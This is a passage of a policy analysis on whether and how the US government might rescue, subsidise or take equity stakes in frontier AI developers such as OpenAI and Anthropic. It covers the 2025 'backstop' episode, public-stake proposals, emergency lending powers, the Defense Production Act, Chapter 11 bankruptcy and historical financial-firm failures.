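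Governments bailed out 11.3% of the politically connected companies and 4.4% of the others. The connected companies' advantage was larger in countries whose governments were receiving help from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Among rescued companies, the connected ones performed worse than the others at the time of the bailout and over the next two years.

The matching makes it unlikely that size, industry or country explains the difference. Connected companies may have needed rescue more often because they took bigger risks, but they may have taken those risks because they expected help from friends in government. The percentages are a poor guide to OpenAI's chances of rescue, because its ties to Washington are mostly of other kinds, such as lobbying. If the government became a shareholder, the tie would be closer than most of those in the study.

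### The backstop episode

On 5 November 2025 the Wall Street Journal interviewed OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, about how the company would pay for its chips. She suggested that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would make the financing possible. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied "Exactly". Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted the exchange in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

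Friar soon retracted the suggestion, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". On 6 November Sacks wrote on X that there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration did want to make permits and electricity easier to obtain.

Altman posted a statement the same day saying that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He added that if OpenAI failed, other companies would carry on serving customers. On 7 November unnamed US officials said that the administration had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

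Sacks's argument about rivals makes his promise easier to believe, because the government has little reason to break the promise if other developers can take on a failed company's customers. But in a slump that left every developer short of cash, his stated reason for refusing a rescue would no longer apply.

OpenAI never received a guarantee, and the episode may also have hurt the company. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from a general impression that Washington would save it than from an actual bailout. Investors with that impression are more willing to fund data centres, and politicians who fear a stock-market crash are more willing to grant favourable policies. The impression helps OpenAI most when nobody discusses it. Friar's remark forced the White House to answer, and in a real emergency OpenAI would now find it harder to claim that it had never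 planned on a bailout.

### Subsidy or rescue

A subsidy pays a company, which may be healthy, to do something the government wants, such as building a factory, whereas a rescue goes to a company because it is failing. OpenAI has asked for both tax credits and loan guarantees, and critics have often described them together as requests for a bailout.

| Form of help | When the government pays | What an AI developer gains |
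|---|---|---|
| Tax credit for data centres | When a company builds one | Cheaper computing |
| Loan guarantee for factories making chips or grid equipment | If the manufacturer defaults | A larger supply of equipment |
| Loan guarantee for chips in data centres | If the data-centre borrower defaults | Cheaper computing, and less risk that lenders pull out |
| Emergency loan to the developer | When the developer can't pay its bills | Time to find other money |

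A loan guarantee is a subsidy from the day the government signs it and can become a rescue later. If a data-centre company can borrow $50 billion at 9% interest without a guarantee and at 5% with one, the guarantee saves it $2 billion a year. The government pays nothing at first. If the AI developer renting the building fails and the borrower defaults, taxpayers could owe as much as $50 billion, minus what the chips and the building sell for.

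On 27 October 2025, nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI wrote to the White House asking for a 35% tax credit that Congress had created for semiconductor factories to be extended to AI servers and data centres. It also suggested grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of power grid equipment. Altman acknowledged in November that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for chip factories. These were requests for subsidies. Friar's suggestion went further, because a guarantee on the chips in data centres would protect lenders if OpenAI could not cover its costs.

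Leicht complains that after Friar's remark, critics treated even OpenAI's sound proposals as attempts to get a bailout. That complaint seems fair in the case of the October letter. But OpenAI had also recommended to the White House in March 2025 "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. That wording is broad enough to cover the companies that borrow to build OpenAI's data centres.

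Warren sent her first letter about this on 18 November 2025 to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She suspected OpenAI of deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have no choice but to help, like the developer with the ambitious plan in the example above. She asked whether officials had prepared an "explicit or implicit backstop" for any AI company, and whether they would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries needed for national defence. She asked for answers by 1 December.

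The White House had not replied by late January, according to *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). A reply would have settled only part of the matter, because an implicit backstop exists whenever lenders expect help, even if officials can truthfully say that they have no plan for one.

On 28 January Warren wrote to Altman to ask what OpenAI had said to the government about loan guarantees, how much they would reduce its interest costs, and whether it would share any resulting gains with taxpayers. She asked for answers by 13 February. She also noted that Altman's statement rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres but not for the AI industry as a whole. An industry-wide programme would help OpenAI a great deal because its spending commitments are so large.

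Warren's financial case is weaker. She calculated a gap of up to $300 billion between OpenAI's plans to spend $1.4 trillion over eight years and its expected revenue. She overstated the gap by leaving out revenue before 2028, but understated it by assuming that OpenAI could spend all its later revenue on these plans. OpenAI's purchase commitments in March 2026 were $665 billion, less than half of the $1.4 trillion.

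Warren objects to subsidies on terms that leave taxpayers with the losses while executives and shareholders keep the profits. She doesn't oppose subsidies in general, and in both letters she called tax credits and loan guarantees important tools for supporting industry and creating jobs. Her objection is also the main argument for giving the public a share in the companies.

### The proposals for public stakes

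President Donald Trump took up that idea seven months after his officials had ruled out a backstop. On 5 June 2026 he told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He described it as almost a partnership with the American public that "would make 'em rich". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that Altman had been promoting the idea to the administration for the past year.

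Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, opposed a much larger plan from Senator Bernie Sanders. Fortune (2026) reported that he still recognised its appeal, even to conservatives. He blamed AI executives for talking up the technology's dangers without explaining its benefits.

Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares that a state-owned investment fund would hold for the public. On 2 July, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting that each leading developer give the US government a 5% stake.

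| Proposal | Size of the stake | Who would hold it | Would companies have a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June | 50% | A sovereign wealth fund | No |
| Trump, June | Not decided | The US government | Yes |
| OpenAI, July | 5% | US sovereign funds | Yes |
| Anthropic, October | 5%, rising with the company's value | A company owned by Anthropic | Yes |

Unlike OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta had reportedly shown little interest in a government stake by mid-June, and the administration had made no decision, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. In July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* reported that Anthropic and the White House had held no talks about one.

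Sanders points out in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that Anthropic had suggested "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." as a possible policy. But the plan Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026 gives the government no shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic would own the new fund outright and use it to make grants, perhaps to help workers who lose their jobs because of AI. The board could add another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rose by 50% from an undisclosed baseline. Shareholders still had to approve the plan.

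*Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) links the announcement to growing public hostility towards AI. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, urged Anthropic to give shares to the public and promised SpaceX stock to every American child. Anthropic would not say whether any of its fund's shares would go directly to Americans (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*).

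If Anthropic failed, its fund and the grants would lose their value. The charities expecting those grants might lobby for a rescue, but the government would have no investment to protect. If every American child held shares, the political pressure would be much stronger, because the children's parents vote.

None of the plans for government ownership had taken effect by late October, when Hornstein noted in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some public pension funds would profit from Anthropic's listing long before any of those plans took effect. Anthropic then raised $81.3 billion in its listing and another $26 billion in a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It therefore has little need for the government as an investor. As of December 2026, the clearest refusal of a rescue is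 still the one Sacks and the unnamed officials gave in November 2025, before Trump became publicly interested in the government owning shares in the companies.

### How much the public would gain

Supporters of public stakes argue that AI companies have built their products partly from other people's work. Sanders says that AI rests on "the work of millions and millions of people", including everything they have written online (Fortune, 2026). If the companies become as valuable as their investors hope, a public fund would spread some of that wealth to people who own no shares. The fund could also help workers whose jobs AI replaces.

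At today's prices, the 5% version would be worth roughly $400 to each of about 340 million Americans, which would not fulfil Trump's prediction that "the public will become very rich". A 5% stake in Anthropic is worth $75 billion at its listing value of $1.5 trillion, and the same stake in OpenAI is worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion it is asking investors to accept. Half of both companies would be worth about $4,000 per person, if such a large tax did not reduce their value.

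Norway's sovereign wealth fund, built with oil revenue, holds more than $390,000 for each citizen, according to *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026). Zuckerman reports that economists warn the United States would have to borrow to create a fund because it runs a budget deficit. That objection applies if the government buys the shares, but not if companies donate them or use them to pay a tax.

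### Whether a stake would be a hidden backstop

Zuckerman suspects that developers want public shareholders as insurance against regulation, competition from China and their own difficulty making a profit. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer, raised a similar possibility in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Altman says he wants to share AI's gains, but he may also want to get the government on his side.

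Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a reason to help the company grow. Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the public-interest group Public Knowledge, told Quartz (2026) that the government might hesitate to enforce safety rules if doing so would reduce "the value of its own investment".

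A government's financial incentive to rescue a developer depends heavily on how much of the developer it already owns. Suppose a developer needs $50 billion that the government won't get back, and the rescue would raise the value of its existing shares by $200 billion. A government with a 5% stake would gain only $10 billion, so it would need another reason to pay, such as limiting the damage to lenders. With 25% it would break even, and with 50% it would come out $50 billion ahead.

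Sanders's bill, which the companies have most reason to fear, would therefore also give the government the strongest financial reason to save them. Sanders wants public ownership to give people control as well as money, so that they can "stop what's bad". If the government used that control to stop a developer from signing contracts it could not afford, the developer would be less likely to need rescuing. But the government might just as easily encourage expansion, since it would receive half the gains.

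A small stake can still tip a close decision, as the stake worth 15 did in the first example. But the stake may be worth very little by the time a developer asks for help. If OpenAI's shares fell 90%, the $62.5 billion stake would be worth $6.25 billion. The government should count only the value that a rescue could recover.

The pressure for a rescue would also depend on how the government holds its shares. A fund that owned 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic would lose $50 billion if OpenAI's value fell by $1 trillion. If customers moved to Anthropic and its value rose by $600 billion, the fund would regain $30 billion. Its managers would then have less reason to ask for a rescue than if the fund owned shares only in OpenAI. If a slump hit both companies, the fund would lose on both stakes, and the pressure to rescue them would be greater.

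An April policy paper from OpenAI described a public fund that would hold a wide range of long-term assets, EconoTimes reports. Such a fund would depend even less on any one developer. Taking a fixed 5% of each AI company, as Altman reportedly suggested in July, would concentrate the public's money in the industry that might need help.

Trump has made at least ten deals for government stakes in private companies since returning to office, including one in the chipmaker Intel, according to Quartz. Investors could reasonably see a stake in OpenAI as part of that policy rather than a sign that OpenAI was in trouble. But the stake would still give the government something to lose if OpenAI later failed.

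### AI as a strategic asset

A government might rescue a developer even if it owns no shares in it, because it thinks the country needs advanced AI for its economy and defence. Leicht accepts that the United States and its allies have a strong interest in keeping American companies at the frontier, and thinks some public support for construction is justified. But he separates support for the industry from the interests of any one company. The government could speed up permits for everyone's data centres, for example, and still leave OpenAI responsible for its own debts.

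But he doubts that the distinction would survive a crisis. OpenAI has so many contracts with other companies, and investors identify it so closely with AI, that its failure might damage the rest of the industry. An official who cared only about American AI might then have to care about OpenAI as well. This is plausible if demand slumps, but less so if OpenAI fails because customers prefer Anthropic. Anthropic raised $107 billion from investors in November, which suggests that investors can stay confident in one developer while doubting another.

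Leicht still thinks a bailout is unlikely. OpenAI employs few people, most of them in California, where presidential elections are rarely close. Much of the money investors have promised is for unbuilt data centres, and other companies could use the existing buildings and chips. He also expects the strategic argument to weaken after a crash, because people would ask why such an important technology had failed to meet its revenue targets.

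That last argument was stronger when he made it, soon after Friar's interview. Models have improved so much since then that an official could easily believe both that AI is vital and that a particular developer has spent too much on it. The government already treats some models as strategically important. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards, then lifted the controls, according to PYMNTS. A company with weak finances can still own a model that the government would not want to lose or see sold to a foreign buyer.

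The government could keep such a model without saving the company's shareholders. Schneier (2026) argues for this in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. If investors decide that the two companies will never earn enough, he would rather the government own and run their products than rescue the private businesses. He also considers turning the companies into non-profit organisations or university research centres.

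Schneier's plan would avoid rewarding shareholders for taking too much risk, but it would be expensive. The government would have to pay for staff and computing, and OpenAI alone is on track to use up $45 billion in cash this year.

### Campaigns to rule out a rescue

Some campaigners want politicians to reject a bailout before anyone asks for one. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) make this case to Democrats in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*. They work with the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the US executive branch. They argue that Barack Obama's presidency suffered because voters thought he had rescued bankers but not ordinary people, and that Democrats could build a lasting majority after an AI crash if they refused to help the industry's executives and investors.

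In the model, such a campaign raises the political cost of a rescue. If that cost rises from 60 to 70, the government with a stake worth 15 lets the developer fail, because failure would cost it only 65. Politicians who had promised voters that they would refuse a rescue would also lose support if they changed their minds. Investors who noticed this would lend less freely and examine a developer's finances more closely, so the campaign could reduce risk even if no developer ever failed.

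AI's unpopularity makes it easier to refuse a rescue. Leicht thinks a bailout could become a liability for any White House that approved one. When he wrote, some Republican dissidents and presidential hopefuls were already positioning themselves against AI, and he thought left-wing populists could easily do the same. Trump's supporters include some of AI's fiercest critics. Lichtenberg reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, has attacked AI companies on his programme for destroying jobs and concentrating power.

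But the campaigners are asking politicians to bind themselves before they know how much damage a failure would do. If a developer's collapse threatened voters' jobs or savings, the same politicians might decide that refusing help would be less popular than a rescue. As in the run model, ruling out a rescue could also cause a company to fail that would otherwise have survived.

A government can make its promise not to rescue a developer easier to believe by reducing the damage that a failure would do. It could require federal agencies to test a second developer's models in advance, so that they could switch if the first supplier failed. Bank supervisors could limit how much any one bank lends against data centres rented by the same developer. If such measures cut the damage from 50 to 30, then even with a public stake worth 15, letting the developer fail would cost 45 and rescuing it would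 cost 60, so the government would lose less by keeping its promise.

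## What US law allows: emergency powers and bankruptcy

Whatever officials had promised before, they would still need a law that allowed them to rescue a developer and money that Congress had approved. The developer in the earlier example has $2 billion in the bank and a $3 billion computing bill due on Friday, so it needs another $1 billion by then.

| Power | Who decides | Earliest help | Main obstacle |
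|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve emergency programme | Fed governors and the Treasury secretary | Days to announce, perhaps months to lend | Cannot target one company |
| Defense Production Act guarantee | The president | 10 days, if the aim is to prevent bankruptcy | Needs money set aside by Congress |
| Defense Production Act loan | The president | Days in a national emergency, otherwise usually 30 | Needs money set aside by Congress |
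| Defense Production Act purchase | The president | Days, with a waiver | Little money left in the fund |
| Energy or chip programme | Energy or Commerce Department | Months | Pays for power plants and chip factories |
| Change to a federal contract | The agency that signed it | Days or weeks | Limited to the agency's budget |
| Special act | Congress and the president | About two weeks, in a severe crisis | Votes |
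| Chapter 11 bankruptcy | The developer | The same day | Stops old bills but brings in no cash |

### Federal Reserve emergency lending

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Five of the Fed's seven governors must normally vote for a programme, and the Treasury secretary must approve it first. Congress tightened the section in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the U.S. Code lists no amendment since.

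The 2010 changes rule out a programme for one developer. The text that the Federal Reserve publishes excludes any programme that exists to help "a single and specific company" avoid bankruptcy. The Fed's own regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability and terms of credit* (2022), also requires at least five companies to be eligible and the programme to supply cash to part of the financial system.

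Officials might try to get round the ban on single-company programmes by opening a programme to every frontier developer. Sacks counted at least five, which would meet the Fed's five-company minimum. But AI developers are not part of the financial system, and if only OpenAI needed the money, the programme would plainly be a rescue of OpenAI. The Fed could change the minimum, which is its own rule, but only Congress can lift the ban.

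The Fed also may not lend to an insolvent borrower. It treats a company as insolvent if the company is in bankruptcy or has generally not paid its undisputed debts during the previous 90 days. The developer in the example has paid its debts until now, so its chief executive could truthfully certify that it is solvent under this test, even if its debts exceeded its assets. The Fed could still reject the certification.

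Collateral for a Federal Reserve loan would be harder to find. The Fed must value whatever a borrower pledges before it lends, and a developer that rents its servers has little to pledge except its models and customer contracts. A rival could make those models obsolete before the loan came due.

In 2020 the Fed nevertheless helped non-financial companies. The Congressional Research Service (2020) counted nine emergency programmes by mid-April and noted that they reached further than those of 2008. To support corporate bonds, for example, the Treasury put money into a special-purpose company to absorb the first losses. The Fed lent the rest, and the company bought the bonds of many businesses. Most of these businesses were not financial, but the programme met the legal test because the bond market is part of the financial system.

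A copy of that programme would not have helped OpenAI in March 2026, when it had no debt. The 2020 version was for businesses that already issued bonds, generally only those with a good credit rating on the day before the announcement. It was also slow. The Fed announced it on 23 March 2020 but did not start buying individual companies' existing bonds until 16 June, and the part for newly issued bonds did not open until 29 June.

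Congress has since barred the Fed from reopening its pandemic programmes for corporate bonds, municipal debt and loans to mid-sized businesses (Labonte 2021). It did not bar the programme for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from a pool of loans or leases. Some data-centre debt takes this form, so a similar programme could help holders of that debt.

### Why the 85% test excludes developers

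The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives officials two further powers over large financial companies. A council of regulators can place a company under Fed supervision while it is still healthy. If the company later fails and threatens the financial system, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, can take it over. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential operations going while it winds the company down, and shareholders usually get nothing.

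Bank groups qualify automatically. Any other company qualifies only if at least 85% of its revenue comes from financial activities such as lending, insurance or investing, although for Fed supervision it is enough if 85% of its assets are related to those activities. A developer with $40 billion of revenue would need $34 billion of it to come from finance, and OpenAI isn't close to that share.

A private credit fund that lends to data centres could pass the test. Officials could therefore supervise some of a developer's creditors, and take over a failing one, while the developer went through ordinary bankruptcy.

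### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the best existing way for the government to help a single company, but most of it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. A stopgap law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended it from 30 September. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a five-year renewal, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

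Congress has let the act lapse before, in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new contracts that give defence orders priority, the law firm Haynes Boone explains.

While the act is in force, the president can have an agency guarantee a private loan to a company that supplies technology or services essential to national defence. AI models could plausibly qualify, since the military uses them. But the U.S. Code forbids using guarantees mainly to prevent a bankruptcy, unless the president certifies that the bankruptcy would directly and substantially harm defence production. Congress must receive the certification ten days before the guarantee is made, so the guarantee would come three days too late for the developer in the example.

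The borrower must also offer security worth at least 20% of the loan, or $200 million on a $1 billion loan, and show a reasonable prospect of repaying the loan. The lender normally shares the risk, because the Federal Acquisition Regulation limits a guarantee to less than the whole loan unless the circumstances are exceptional, the company's work is vital to defence and no other financing is suitable.

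A direct government loan avoids the ten-day wait, because the section on loans does not ban their use to prevent bankruptcy. Private lenders must first have refused to lend on reasonable terms. If federal support for the same shortage would exceed $50 million, the president must also notify Congress and wait 30 days, but can waive that wait in a national emergency or to prevent severe harm to defence. Both loans and guarantees need money that Congress has set aside in advance. Congress suspended that requirement for two years in 2020, which shows that it can be lifted in an emergency, but only if Congress acts.

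The government can use the act's purchasing power even more quickly. It can promise to buy something that defence needs. Purchases above $50 million normally require an act of Congress, but the president can waive that requirement too. On 22 October 2026, Trump waived the usual requirements for oil projects without naming a specific project, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). In a similar memorandum, the president could call AI essential to defence and commit the government to buying a developer's services.

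The harder problem is money. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) traces recent awards to $1 billion that Congress provided in 2025. Officials describe it as energy money, but the law did not require it to be spent on energy. The awards include up to $425 million for coal plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. That leaves about $400 million at most, before any payment to a Texas oil refinery that the administration has also promised to help. At its average rate of cash outflow this year, OpenAI would use up $400 million in just over three days.

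The same money could support more lending through a guarantee, because the government has to set aside only the loss it expects. If it expected to lose 10% of the loans, $400 million could support $4 billion in loans, provided Congress had also set a ceiling on the total. If it expected to lose half, $400 million would support only $800 million in loans, less than the developer in the example needs.

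The Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion for the act's programmes in 2027. That is as much as OpenAI uses up in eight months, but the request includes large sums for chemicals, minerals and missiles. Congress would have to approve both the money and any shift of it to supporting AI developers.

The president could also use the act to make a cloud company serve the military before its other customers. Defence users might then keep their AI tools, but the developer would get no extra cash. Taking over the company would need a new law or willing sellers, because Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953.

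### Other programmes, contracts and a special act

The Energy Department lends to power projects, and the chip subsidies that Congress created in 2022 pay for semiconductor factories. Both can make computing cheaper in the long run. In November 2025, the department lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. Such loans take months to approve, and the money goes to the power company. The government converted chip grants into a stake in Intel in 2025, but Intel had those grants because it makes chips.

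Federal agencies that already use a developer's models could buy more access to them. They generally may not pay before delivery, so prepaying for several years of access would require an exception. One exception is a 1958 law that lets defence agencies make advance payments, or amend contracts in a supplier's favour, when that would help national defence. The agency can spend only money it already has, and it must notify Congress of large changes.

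Congress can remove all these limits by passing a law. In March 2020 it passed the CARES Act two weeks after Trump declared a national emergency over Covid-19. The Congressional Oversight Commission, which monitored the spending, reported that the act gave the Treasury $46 billion for loans and guarantees, mostly to airlines. The act reserved up to $17 billion of this for businesses "critical to maintaining national security", an amount that would cover OpenAI's current outflow for about four and a half months. It made another $454 billion available to support the Fed's programmes.

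A law for one company would probably come with tougher conditions. A 1971 law written for the aircraft maker Lockheed let the government guarantee loans only if officials expected repayment and found that the company's failure would seriously harm the economy or employment of the country or a region. The lender also had to certify that it would not lend without the guarantee, according to the U.S. Code. OpenAI might meet the condition on economic harm through its effect on suppliers and share prices. Repayment would be harder to show, since it would depend on the revenue forecasts that private investors had just rejected.

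### Help for the lenders

Officials can help a developer's lenders much more easily than the developer itself. A regional Federal Reserve Bank can lend to a generally sound commercial bank overnight, or for a few weeks, without a vote of the Fed's governors or the Treasury's approval. To help funds and bondholders, the Fed would need a section 13(3) programme. It could easily find the five eligible lenders such a programme requires, and those lenders are part of the financial system.

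In the circular deal described earlier, the data-centre company defaulted on its loan from a private credit fund, which had borrowed from a bank. The Fed could lend to the bank against the bank's other assets, so the bank would not have to demand immediate repayment from the fund. The bank could then keep lending to other customers, and the fund would have time to find a new tenant for the data centre, but the developer would receive nothing.

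These loans would slow the forced selling that spreads losses to other companies, but they would not cover the lenders' losses. The fund would still own a data centre with no tenant, and the Fed would expect full repayment with interest. The Fed's regulation also stops lenders from passing emergency programme money on to an insolvent company, so the loans couldn't be used to fund the developer indirectly.

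Unless Congress passes a special act, a shareholder in OpenAI has very little legal basis for expecting a rescue, but a bank that lent against data centres can reasonably expect access to emergency cash if its own finances are sound.

### Chapter 11, step by step

If a struggling AI developer gets no help, it can file for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court deals with its debts. Its managers usually stay in charge, but they need the court's permission for anything outside ordinary business.

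Filing for bankruptcy immediately stops creditors from collecting what the developer already owes. The developer keeps its $2 billion, and the cloud company must wait for its $3 billion along with the other creditors. The cloud company usually can't cancel the contract or switch off the servers just because the developer has gone bankrupt. But the developer must pay for the computing it uses after filing. It must also file before the cloud company lawfully ends the contract, because bankruptcy does not revive a contract that has already ended.

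Next, the developer can look for new loans. The judge can let a new lender rank ahead of existing unsecured creditors and take collateral that no one else has a claim on. A developer that had not borrowed before could probably offer a first claim on almost everything it owns. But a developer can't force investors to honour earlier promises to buy its shares or lend it money, so on the day it files, it may lose the committed funding it had counted in its runway.

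The developer then decides which contracts to keep. To keep one, it must pay what is overdue and show that it can make future payments. If it rejects one, the supplier can claim damages, but only as an ordinary creditor. Suppose the developer rejects a cloud contract with $40 billion of payments left, and the cloud company rents the same servers to others for $25 billion. The cloud company then has a claim for the remaining $15 billion. If ordinary creditors get 20 cents on the dollar, it receives $3 billion and loses $12 billion.

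The owner of a rented building can fare worse, because bankruptcy law caps claims for future rent. On a lease with ten years left at $1 billion a year, the cap is about $1.5 billion, even if the building stays empty. If claims were paid at 20 cents on the dollar, the owner would get $300 million. Because the cap can reduce a claim by so much, the two sides would probably fight over whether a data-centre contract was a lease of a building or a purchase of computing.

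A developer in bankruptcy can either agree with its creditors on a plan to reduce its debts or sell the business. A sale is faster, and the judge can free the buyer from most of the old debts. General Motors transferred its main business to a new company about 40 days after it filed for bankruptcy in 2009, but it had prepared the sale in advance and had government funding.

### What happens to the models, data and staff

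Model weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, stored as computer files. They may be a developer's most valuable asset, but courts have rarely dealt with them. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains that a bankrupt company's estate includes nearly every legal interest it holds, but AI products often mix the company's own code and data with components it licenses from others.

Ownership is a particular problem for small companies that adapt someone else's model. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues point out that such a company often controls its own changes but not the underlying model. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models from scratch, so they have a much clearer claim to the weights. Even so, Baker Donelson, another law firm, considers the treatment of weights in bankruptcy an open question. The bankruptcy of Builder.ai's parent company in June 2025, the first prominent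 AI bankruptcy of recent years, was mainly about alleged fraud and did little to settle the question.

A cloud company that stores the weights does not own them, and the halt on collection prevents it from seizing them to recover a debt. The developer could sell the weights to one buyer or license copies to several. Licensing might keep more services running, but a buyer would pay less for a model that its rivals also had, and each additional copy would increase the risk of theft.

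Existing licences could keep some services running even if the developer closed. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. Bankruptcy law generally lets a licensee keep using intellectual property after the owner rejects the licence, as long as the licensee keeps paying. If OpenAI rejected the licence in bankruptcy, Microsoft could still run the models it already had but could not make OpenAI produce new ones.

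Customer data is harder to transfer. Chat histories can contain medical details or company secrets, and users agreed to a particular privacy policy. If a sale would break that policy, an independent ombudsman advises the judge on the risks to consumers. The law firm Spencer Fane warns that a bankruptcy sale may not override European or Californian privacy law, so regulators could still pursue the buyer. The firm also doubts that users agreed to let a competitor train models on their data. A buyer that took over the whole service and followed the old policy would have fewer problems than one that wanted only the data.

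No bankruptcy rule requires a developer or a buyer to keep the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour. These employees bring in little revenue, so a lender that wants quick repayment may press the company to cut them. They may also leave on their own, because their shares are probably worthless and the law restricts bonuses meant to keep senior managers from leaving. The developer must still obey state and federal safety laws, and regulators can enforce them during the bankruptcy. But it needs staff to comply with those laws and to guard the model weights until the sale closes.

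### Who would be allowed to buy

The highest bidder might be foreign. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, can review a foreign purchase that gives control of an American company, and some smaller investments in companies with sensitive technology or data. The committee can set conditions on a deal, and the president can block it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists the review law among the sections of the act with no expiry date, so this power will survive even if other sections expire.

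A full review can take more than three months, so a foreign bidder would have to offer enough extra to make up for the delay and the chance of refusal. For a frontier model, refusal seems likely unless the bidder comes from a close ally or accepts strict limits on access to the weights. The brief export controls on two of Anthropic's models in June suggest that officials would examine such a bid closely.

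American rivals could close a deal sooner, but they may face objections from competition authorities. The first waiting period in a bankruptcy sale is 15 days, half the usual time, though regulators can extend it by asking for more information. The buyers most able to run the models, such as Google, Microsoft or Anthropic, would also reduce competition the most by acquiring them. If the only alternative were closure, a judge would probably approve a sale to one of these companies, and regulators might accept it.

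### Whether the models could keep running

Training uses far more computing than serving customers does, so a bankrupt developer could save a lot of money by stopping training. The table shows a hypothetical developer's monthly cash flow, in billions of dollars, before bankruptcy and after it has filed and rejected its training contracts.

| | Before filing | After filing, all customers stay | After filing, half of revenue goes | After filing, three quarters of revenue goes |
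|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Computing for users | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Staff and other costs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Training | 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lawyers and advisers | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Monthly cash flow | −0.90 | +0.85 | +0.15 | −0.20 |

Even if the hypothetical developer lost three quarters of its revenue, the $2 billion it kept by filing for bankruptcy would last ten months. Anthropic spends a smaller share of its revenue on serving customers than this developer does. OpenAI would find it harder to keep operating because so many of its users pay nothing, and it would probably have to restrict free use within days.

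The savings on training may be smaller in practice. A developer must keep or reject each contract as a whole, so if one contract covers servers for both training models and running them for users, the developer can't keep only the servers for users. It would have to negotiate with the cloud company, which would know that the models couldn't run without its servers.

Still, bankruptcy could probably keep the models running for the two or three months that a sale might take, if the developer filed while it had cash and a working contract with its main supplier. The business would lose value in the meantime, because engineers would leave and the models would fall behind without further training. In a general slump, the developer might not find a buyer or a lender.

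A developer that kept paying its suppliers until it ran out of money would need a new loan from the first day of bankruptcy. A fairly small amount of public money could help a lot. In the worst case in the table, three months of losses come to $600 million, and the government could insist on repayment from the sale before older creditors received anything. Shareholders would have no claim on the money. The Fed couldn't make this loan, because its rules treat a company in bankruptcy as insolvent. The president might be able to make it under the Defense Production Act, if the act was still in force and Congress had provided the money.

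## What happened when banks and financial firms failed

US officials have often had only days to decide whether to save a failing financial firm, though most failures do not force that choice. More than 1,600 American banks closed or received public help between 1980 and 1994, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, and few caused the national alarm that the six firms in the table did.

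| Firm | First alarm to decision | Protected | Lost money | Final public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, a bank (1984) | 10 days | All depositors and other creditors | Shareholders | $1.1 billion |
| Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund (1998) | 3 weeks | Lenders and trading partners | The fund's partners and investors | None |
| Bear Stearns, an investment bank (2008) | Under a week | Creditors, and shareholders in part | Shareholders | None, because the Fed got its money back |
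| Lehman Brothers, an investment bank (2008) | 6 months | Almost nobody | Shareholders and creditors | No rescue |
| AIG, an insurer (2008) | 4 days | Policyholders and trading partners | Shareholders | None, and a gain of about $23 billion |
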